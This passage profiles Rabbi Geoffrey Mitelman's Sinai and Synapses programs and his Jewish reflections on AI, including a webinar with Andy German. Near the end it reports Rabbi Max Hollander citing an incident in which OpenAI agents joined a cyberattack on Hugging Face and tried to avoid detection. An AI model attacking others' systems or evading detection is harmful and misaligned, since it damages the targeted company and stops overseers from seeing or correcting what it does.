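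The post dates from the start of the minister's term, so it records hopes. In Patheos' *Call for fellows*, another Fellow looked back after four years and mentioned new contacts among rabbis, religion journalists and NASA scientists. This result is modest and believable, though that post also advertised the next round. Mitelman's favorite example is an evangelical pastor in Calgary and a Jewish mathematics professor in Britain who were helping each other with their books.

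Sinai and Synapses reported that 92 percent of its first 55 Fellows felt the Fellowship had affected their professional lives and that all of them felt it had affected their personal lives. Self-reports are more useful here than in the synagogue program because the Fellowship exists largely to build relationships among its members, who are the best judges of whether it did.

It is harder to say whether the fellowship improves public debate, partly because the organization looks for people who already believe that religion and science can both be of great value. The theologian J. Richard Middleton, in *I have been appointed a Fellow of Sinai and Synapses*, recalls meeting Mitelman at a conference of BioLogos, a Christian organization that promotes the acceptance of evolution. The 2024–2026 group of 18 includes an editor at BioLogos and two staff members of Science for the Church, one of whom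 spent more than ten years at the John Templeton Foundation. It also includes a Minnesota judge, a chemist who teaches Zen, and a rabbi who worked as a physicist at Los Alamos for over 30 years. But committed atheists and creationists, whose quarrel Mitelman wants to calm, would have trouble meeting the entry requirements.

In September 2026, the organization's website still listed the 2024–2026 Fellows as its latest group.

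### Podcasts and courses for clergy

Five members of the 2017–2019 group started the podcast *Down the Wormhole* in August 2019. Zack Jackson, a pastor in Pennsylvania, got the idea at the New York meetings, where he heard excellent conversations that nobody outside the room would hear. Ian Binns, who trains science teachers in North Carolina, had been thinking of a podcast too. The hosts, four Christians and a rabbi, paid for it themselves, according to Faith & Leadership's *New podcast explores the relationship between science and faith*.

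Mitelman had an indirect role in the podcast *Down the Wormhole*. Its hosts credit him on their website with bringing them together, and he was a guest on episode 11. The podcast was still running in 2026, when it released episode 142, the 33rd in a series of interviews with Fellows. That is a long run for a volunteer project, and the podcast is probably the clearest example of the Fellowship producing something that lasted. Mitelman also hosts his own interview podcast, *Sacred Science*.

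Science Education for Jewish Professionals began after AAAS helped ten Christian seminaries add science to their courses and wanted to offer something similar to Jews. Mitelman describes the project in *How Science Can Help Jewish Professionals*, on My Jewish Learning. Sinai and Synapses worked with Clal on webinars for rabbis, including one on whether neuroscience undercuts moral responsibility. Fourteen students at Hebrew Union College took an elective on the neuroscience of prayer, and Hebrew College in Boston ran a public class called "Science and the Soul." AAAS also supplied short videos by scientists, with study guides.

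Mitelman's role was to bring this material to Jewish institutions and explain its uses to clergy. He suggested, for example, that a rabbi who understands cosmology can speak better about the grandeur of creation, and that one who understands epigenetics, the study of how genes switch on and off, can use it in pastoral care. Epigenetics needs more caution than cosmology, because researchers still dispute how far people inherit the effects of their ancestors' trauma, and a grieving family could take a rabbi's summary as settled science.

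## How he came to work on artificial intelligence, and what he says about it

In a 2026 webinar with Andy German, a philosopher at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, Mitelman said that Judaism and artificial intelligence made up about 75 to 80 percent of his work. The estimate was offhand and probably includes some of his older programs, since congregations in Scientists in Synagogues now choose AI as a topic too. The webinar's transcript, Sinai and Synapses' *Outsourcing Humanity*, is the fullest known record of his views on AI.

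### Before the chatbots

In fall 2014, Sinai and Synapses ran an online forum called "Are We Using Technology, or Is Technology Using Us?" Mitelman contributed *How Technology Changes Theology*, which Sinai and Synapses (2015) reposted a year later. It begins in a Target store where he can't find an employee to show him the humidifiers. His explanation, taken from a video by the YouTube educator CGP Grey, is that machines have already replaced muscle and that software that learns will next replace drivers, doctors and even artists, because computers don't need vacations or have sick kids.

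Mitelman was more interested in what this meant for theology. By making things that could learn and grow on their own, people were now in the position many religions give to God, that of a creator who cannot fully control the creation. He recommended process theology, in which God is part of how the world changes rather than a being who steps in from outside. He does not believe that God heals people, for example, but he believes that "God is found in the healing process." He also wrote that soon, "or perhaps even now," people would be unable to control the technology they create. He did not ask what anyone should do about that, and ended by asking whether our view of God can keep up.

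Jeremy Wertheimer, a Google vice president with a doctorate in AI, offered a more practical idea as a guest speaker in about 2017. He addressed more than 100 people at Congregation B'nai Shalom in Westborough on a Scientists in Synagogues grant, an evening recounted in Sinai and Synapses' *What Artificial Intelligence Can Teach Us About Ourselves*. Wertheimer explained that a self-driving car learns from the records of many cars which choices tend to turn out well, and seldom follows a line of code written for the situation it is in. He said that the people who use such a car are still responsible for it, and compared them to the owner of an ox that gores.

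Under the law in Exodus, the owner of an ox that kills someone is guilty only if the ox had gored before and the owner, despite a warning, failed to guard it. Under the Talmud's more detailed rules, an owner generally pays half the damage if the ox has no record of goring and all of it once the ox has gored three times. By this comparison, the owner of a machine with known faults is clearly responsible, while the owner of a new machine is treated leniently. That leniency is hard to defend for a carmaker, which, unlike the owner of an ox, designed the thing that caused the harm.

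### The Digital Future project

Mitelman's main project on technology is "Jewish Education and Jewish Thought for the Digital Future," which he leads with his technology adviser, David Zvi Kalman. The John Templeton Foundation and individual donors fund it. The plan was for a working group of rabbis, educators, academics and technologists, with 12 members in the first year and 25 in the second. They would discuss Jewish questions about AI and other digital tools, produce lesson plans and articles, and build a network for others working on the same questions.

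The mix of members addresses a problem that Zvika Krieger, a Berkeley rabbi who consults for Anthropic and OpenAI, described in Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next* (2026). He complained that most Jewish leaders know little about AI, so that discussing it "can feel like the blind leading the blind." Mitelman learned his science from magazines and books, so he has reason to want technologists among the members.

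The project also gave grants for Jewish education. Sinai and Synapses received applications from 13 states and seven countries and chose eight projects:

- Control + Shift in the Bronx, for work on educational technology
- Central Reform Congregation in St. Louis, for "Strange New Tools: Torah for the Next Generation"
- Alexander Muss High School in Israel, for "Rebooting Shabbat," which helps teenagers enjoy being offline
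- The Leffell School in Hartsdale, New York, for "Farm Togethers vs. LeFarm," on Jewish values in the digital age
- URJ 6 Points Sci-Tech Academy, a Reform summer camp in Massachusetts, for its "Digital Mensches Initiative"
- Scheck Hillel Community School in Miami, for "The Mitzvah Workshop: From Text to Tech"
- Beth David Reform Congregation in Gladwyne, Pennsylvania, for "The Torah of Tech"
- Jewish Educational Services in Baltimore, for "AI & Middot" (*middot* are character traits)

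Only the Baltimore project has AI in its title. The grants were for using or resisting digital tools in ways that build character, particularly curiosity, humility and a sense of community. Mitelman said the applications showed "how much hunger there is" for this among Jewish educators. The applications do show that educators in many places had ideas ready, but grant money also attracts people who were not especially interested before.

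### Kalman and *Belief in the Future*

Kalman has raised separate money from Templeton World Charity Foundation, a sister charity of the John Templeton Foundation, for *Belief in the Future*, a podcast that he hosts and Sinai and Synapses produces. Both grants went to Clal with Kalman as director, so the projects are more his than Mitelman's.

The first grant, the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Building A Better Conversation Between Religion and Technology*, was for $99,993 and ran from February 2024 to February 2025. Kalman planned a podcast, a YouTube series and three book chapters. The foundation credits this grant with launching the podcast, *Belief in the Future*, whose subjects include whether AI deserves rights and what it feels like to pray in a virtual church. The second grant, also from the foundation, is *Cultivating and Communicating Deeper Exchanges Between Religion and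 Technology*. It is for $259,662, runs from December 2025 through June 2027, and pays for 22 to 25 new podcast episodes, marketing, five video essays and the completion of Kalman's book *Jewish Futurism*.

Kalman has also become the more visible of the two men on AI. In April 2026 he attended a private two-day meeting that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, held for members of several minority faiths. Jewish Insider reported that he arrived skeptical and left hopeful. On Lawfare's podcast *Scaling Laws* (2026), he discussed kosher supervision as a model for certifying AI. Kosher agencies inspect food factories and license a symbol to those that pass, so shoppers don't have to trust the manufacturer. The model is attractive, but AI inspectors would first have to agree on what to check, while kosher inspectors already have rules that are centuries old.

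### A chapter, a journal issue and a panel

Mitelman's writing on AI dates mostly from 2025. He wrote the chapter "When Artificiality Collides with Humanity: Can AI Develop a Soul?" for CCAR Press' *Striving to Be Human* (2025), which also has chapters on animals, the beginning and end of life, and human clones. That December he gave an online talk in a synagogue series, *First Thursdays* (2025), on whether AI has intelligence, consciousness or a soul, and on what analogies earlier Jewish texts might offer.

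In the webinar he used one such text, Genesis 2:7, which calls the first human a *nefesh chayah*, a living being. The medieval commentator Rashi points out that the Bible uses the same words for cattle, but adds that the human *nefesh* is the most developed because people have understanding and speech. Mitelman thinks this explains why chatbots disturb people but dishwashers do not. But Rashi was comparing people with animals, which are already alive, so his comment is no reason to think that speech alone could give a machine a soul.

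Mitelman and Sara Tillinger Wolkenfeld, chief learning officer of the online Jewish library Sefaria, guest-edited *AI and the Rabbinate* in the Fall 2025 CCAR Journal. They wrote an introduction, "At the Gates," to seven articles by other contributors. Some discuss rabbis' work, including medical ethics and what happens to rabbinic authority when anyone can ask a machine. Others discuss what makes a human being and whether generative AI is moral. The issue also includes a formal opinion on AI and authorship from the CCAR committee that answers questions of Jewish law.

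On August 5, 2026, Sinai and Synapses and The Forward held a panel on what a distinctly Jewish approach to AI might look like. Sinai and Synapses announced Mitelman, Kalman and Wolkenfeld as the speakers and the Forward reporter Louis Keene as moderator. Wolkenfeld also belongs to the Digital Future working group and wrote the foreword to *Striving to Be Human*. Dan Medwin, who runs the summer camp's project, wrote the book's last chapter before the conclusion. A few people seem to be doing much of this work. Wolkenfeld told Jewish Insider that "it's not clear whose job it is to think about this." Pope Leo XIV issued a 42,000-word encyclical on AI for Catholics in May 2026, but Judaism has no central leader who could issue one.

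Organizations outside the Jewish world have started to notice Mitelman's group. In *Building Towards a Beneficial Future Together*, the Institute for Security and Technology listed Sinai and Synapses among the religion and AI efforts for readers to follow.

### To work and to guard

Mitelman opened the webinar by warning against panic, citing the 1938 newspaper reports that Orson Welles's radio play of *The War of the Worlds* had terrified the country. He said, and media historians broadly agree, that some listeners called the police but that the newspapers largely invented the mass panic because radio was a competitor.

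He then asked whether AI differs from earlier technology in degree or in kind, and gave four reasons to suspect a difference in kind. Americans have adopted chatbots faster than earlier inventions. Using a chatbot feels like talking to someone, while older technologies felt like tools. Some companies want to build AI that can solve any problem, whereas earlier machines each solved a narrow one. Finally, an AI's goals may not match humanity's.

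His main text was Genesis 2:15, in which God puts Adam in the Garden of Eden "to work it and to tend it." The second Hebrew verb also means to guard. Mitelman, who cited the Orthodox thinker Joseph Soloveitchik, takes the first verb as a command to be technological, since technology is how people improve on the natural world. He takes the second as a command to guard against the harm this work can do, including overwork.

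God next forbids Adam to eat from the tree of knowledge of good and bad. Mitelman concluded from this sequence that "technology always outpaces ethics," because people can't know whether an invention is good or bad until it exists. The John Templeton Foundation more cautiously wrote "almost always" in its description of the Digital Future project. Mitelman's own work is an exception, since he wrote about losing control of learning machines eight years before the release of ChatGPT. The Genesis story doesn't fit the claim well either, because God warns Adam that the fruit is deadly before anyone eats it, and people ignore the warning. The claim also weakens the command to guard, because if people can judge a technology only after releasing it, they can't guard against a harm that they cannot undo.

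### Martin Buber and the chatbot

Mitelman discussed everyday chatbot use in terms of two ways of relating described by the Jewish philosopher Martin Buber. In an I–It relation, a person deals with someone or something for a purpose. In an I–Thou relation, a person meets another as a whole being. Mitelman likes his dry cleaner but has an I–It relation with him, and he sees nothing wrong with that. He is fairly relaxed about people who use a chatbot in the same way, though he sees real questions about education and intellectual property. He worries about people who treat a chatbot as a Thou, "because there is no 'thou' coming back to you."

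Buber himself wrote in *I and Thou* (1923) that a person can enter an I–Thou relation with a tree, and he would not say whether the tree was conscious. Mitelman therefore needs more than a chatbot's lack of a mind to show that it can't be a Thou. The example of ELIZA gives him a better argument. People confided in this 1960s program, which imitated a therapist with a small stock of replies such as "tell me more." Unlike a tree, a chatbot produces the words of a friend, and a lonely person may well believe them.

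Mitelman added that people benefit from the friction of dealing with other people, who are messy. He hopes that many will come back to human company once they see what they have been missing. German agreed that the need for company would last but was less confident that people would keep their skills. He said that he and Mitelman learned to read, write and think before they used a chatbot, and that nobody yet knows how far those abilities will weaken in people who grow up with one.

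### Where Mitelman and German disagree

German holds that AI is not conscious or intelligent and never could be. He thinks people who disagree unknowingly assume that a mind needs no living body, that consciousness can arise from parts that lack it, and that intelligence means having a lot of data. He draws on Aristotle, who saw reason as an activity that shapes a whole human life, including the hands and the upright walk.

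Mitelman tended to agree about consciousness but not about intelligence. If intelligence means "trying to achieve a goal of some kind," he said, AI has a form of it. This definition avoids German's complaint about data, because it concerns what a system does and not how much it has stored. His complaint about bodies may still apply. They did not pursue the point, but German had said that AI has no desires, and he could have replied that something without desires doesn't *try* to do anything. Mitelman's definition is also broad enough to include a thermostat.

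The definition matters because an AI system that pursues a goal skillfully can do a great deal of damage whether or not it wants anything. Someone worried about a system's goals therefore has good reason to use a definition like Mitelman's. German's main fear is about people. He said that many find their humanity a burden and are looking for something to hand it to.

### "Quintessentially" human

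In the webinar, Mitelman says it is a mistake to define a human being as whatever AI can't do. He compares this to the "God of the gaps," historians of science's name for a theology in which God does whatever science can't yet explain, which leaves God less to do as science advances. He prefers a question from his friend Sam Arbesman, a scientist at the venture capital firm Lux Capital, who asks what is *quintessentially* human instead of what is *uniquely* human. People can then decide to reserve an activity for humans even if a machine does it well.

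Mitelman values studying a text with other people more than knowing the answer, and he thinks AI can help by turning up new questions. He is willing to give up the printed book. When an audience member asked what duty rabbis have to keep Jews "the people of the book," he answered "none," which he called intentionally provocative, and compared books to animal sacrifice, an older technology that Jews had replaced.

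His use of Buber doesn't entirely follow this advice. The claim that no Thou comes back from a chatbot is also a gap argument, because it depends on something that people have and AI lacks. If he came to doubt that AI lacks consciousness, he would need to rely instead on the value of human friction and imperfection, which he could defend whether or not AI is conscious.

### Safety, regulation and Hollander's criticism

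Mitelman has said little about AI's largest dangers. In the webinar he mentioned that companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and added, "we can talk about that later," but the speakers never returned to it. He called the possible mismatch between AI's goals and humanity's an open question. Neither speaker discussed human extinction or regulation. When they were asked about layoffs and AI's environmental impact, Mitelman let German answer first and then spoke about finding meaning as work changes, but neither addressed the environment.

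Sinai and Synapses advertised one of Mitelman's sessions by asking whether Jewish leaders have anything to say to "Silicon Valley and legislators." The organizers of *Lunch and Learn*, an event on faith and AI policy in a US Senate office building, listed him as a panelist alongside speakers from Mormon Women for Ethical Government and the conservative think tank American Compass. These notices show that he wants a part in the policy debate, but he appears to have taken no public position on any particular AI law or on the risk of human extinction.

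Rabbi Max Hollander objected to this kind of emphasis in *Jews are having the wrong conversation about artificial intelligence* (November 2026). Jewish conversations about AI, Hollander wrote, have mostly dealt with philosophical questions and with practical uses in Jewish institutions. Hollander called these worthwhile but said that Jews also need to ask how they can help make AI safe, just as they have mobilized over civil rights and the climate. Hollander pointed to an incident in July in which 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in a cyberattack on the software company Hugging Face and tried to avoid detection. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, both Jewish, have called on governments to respond to the danger of AI escaping human control.

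Hollander doesn't name anyone when describing these conversations, but the description fits Mitelman well. One of Hollander's examples of a philosophical question is "What does it mean to be human?", which Mitelman had asked the webinar audience in the same words.

Mitelman could fairly reply that he talks about some of the harms on Hollander's list. Hollander mentions children who died by suicide after turning to AI for mental health support, and companion chatbots that damage real relationships. A legislator who wants to regulate such products has to say what is wrong with them, and Mitelman's reading of Buber suggests that the problem is that users come to trust something that cannot trust them in return. Genesis 2:15 also gives Jews a religious reason to care about safety, and the law of the goring ox, which came to his program through Wertheimer, bears on who should pay for the damage.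 A company whose agents have already attacked someone else's computers is like an owner whose ox has gored and who now has to guard it.

This reply is much weaker on loss of control. People can want AI agents to stop attacking companies without an account of what is quintessentially human, and a command to guard the garden doesn't settle whether governments should license AI developers or slow them down. Mitelman raised loss of control himself in 2014, and both then and in 2026 he went on to other questions.
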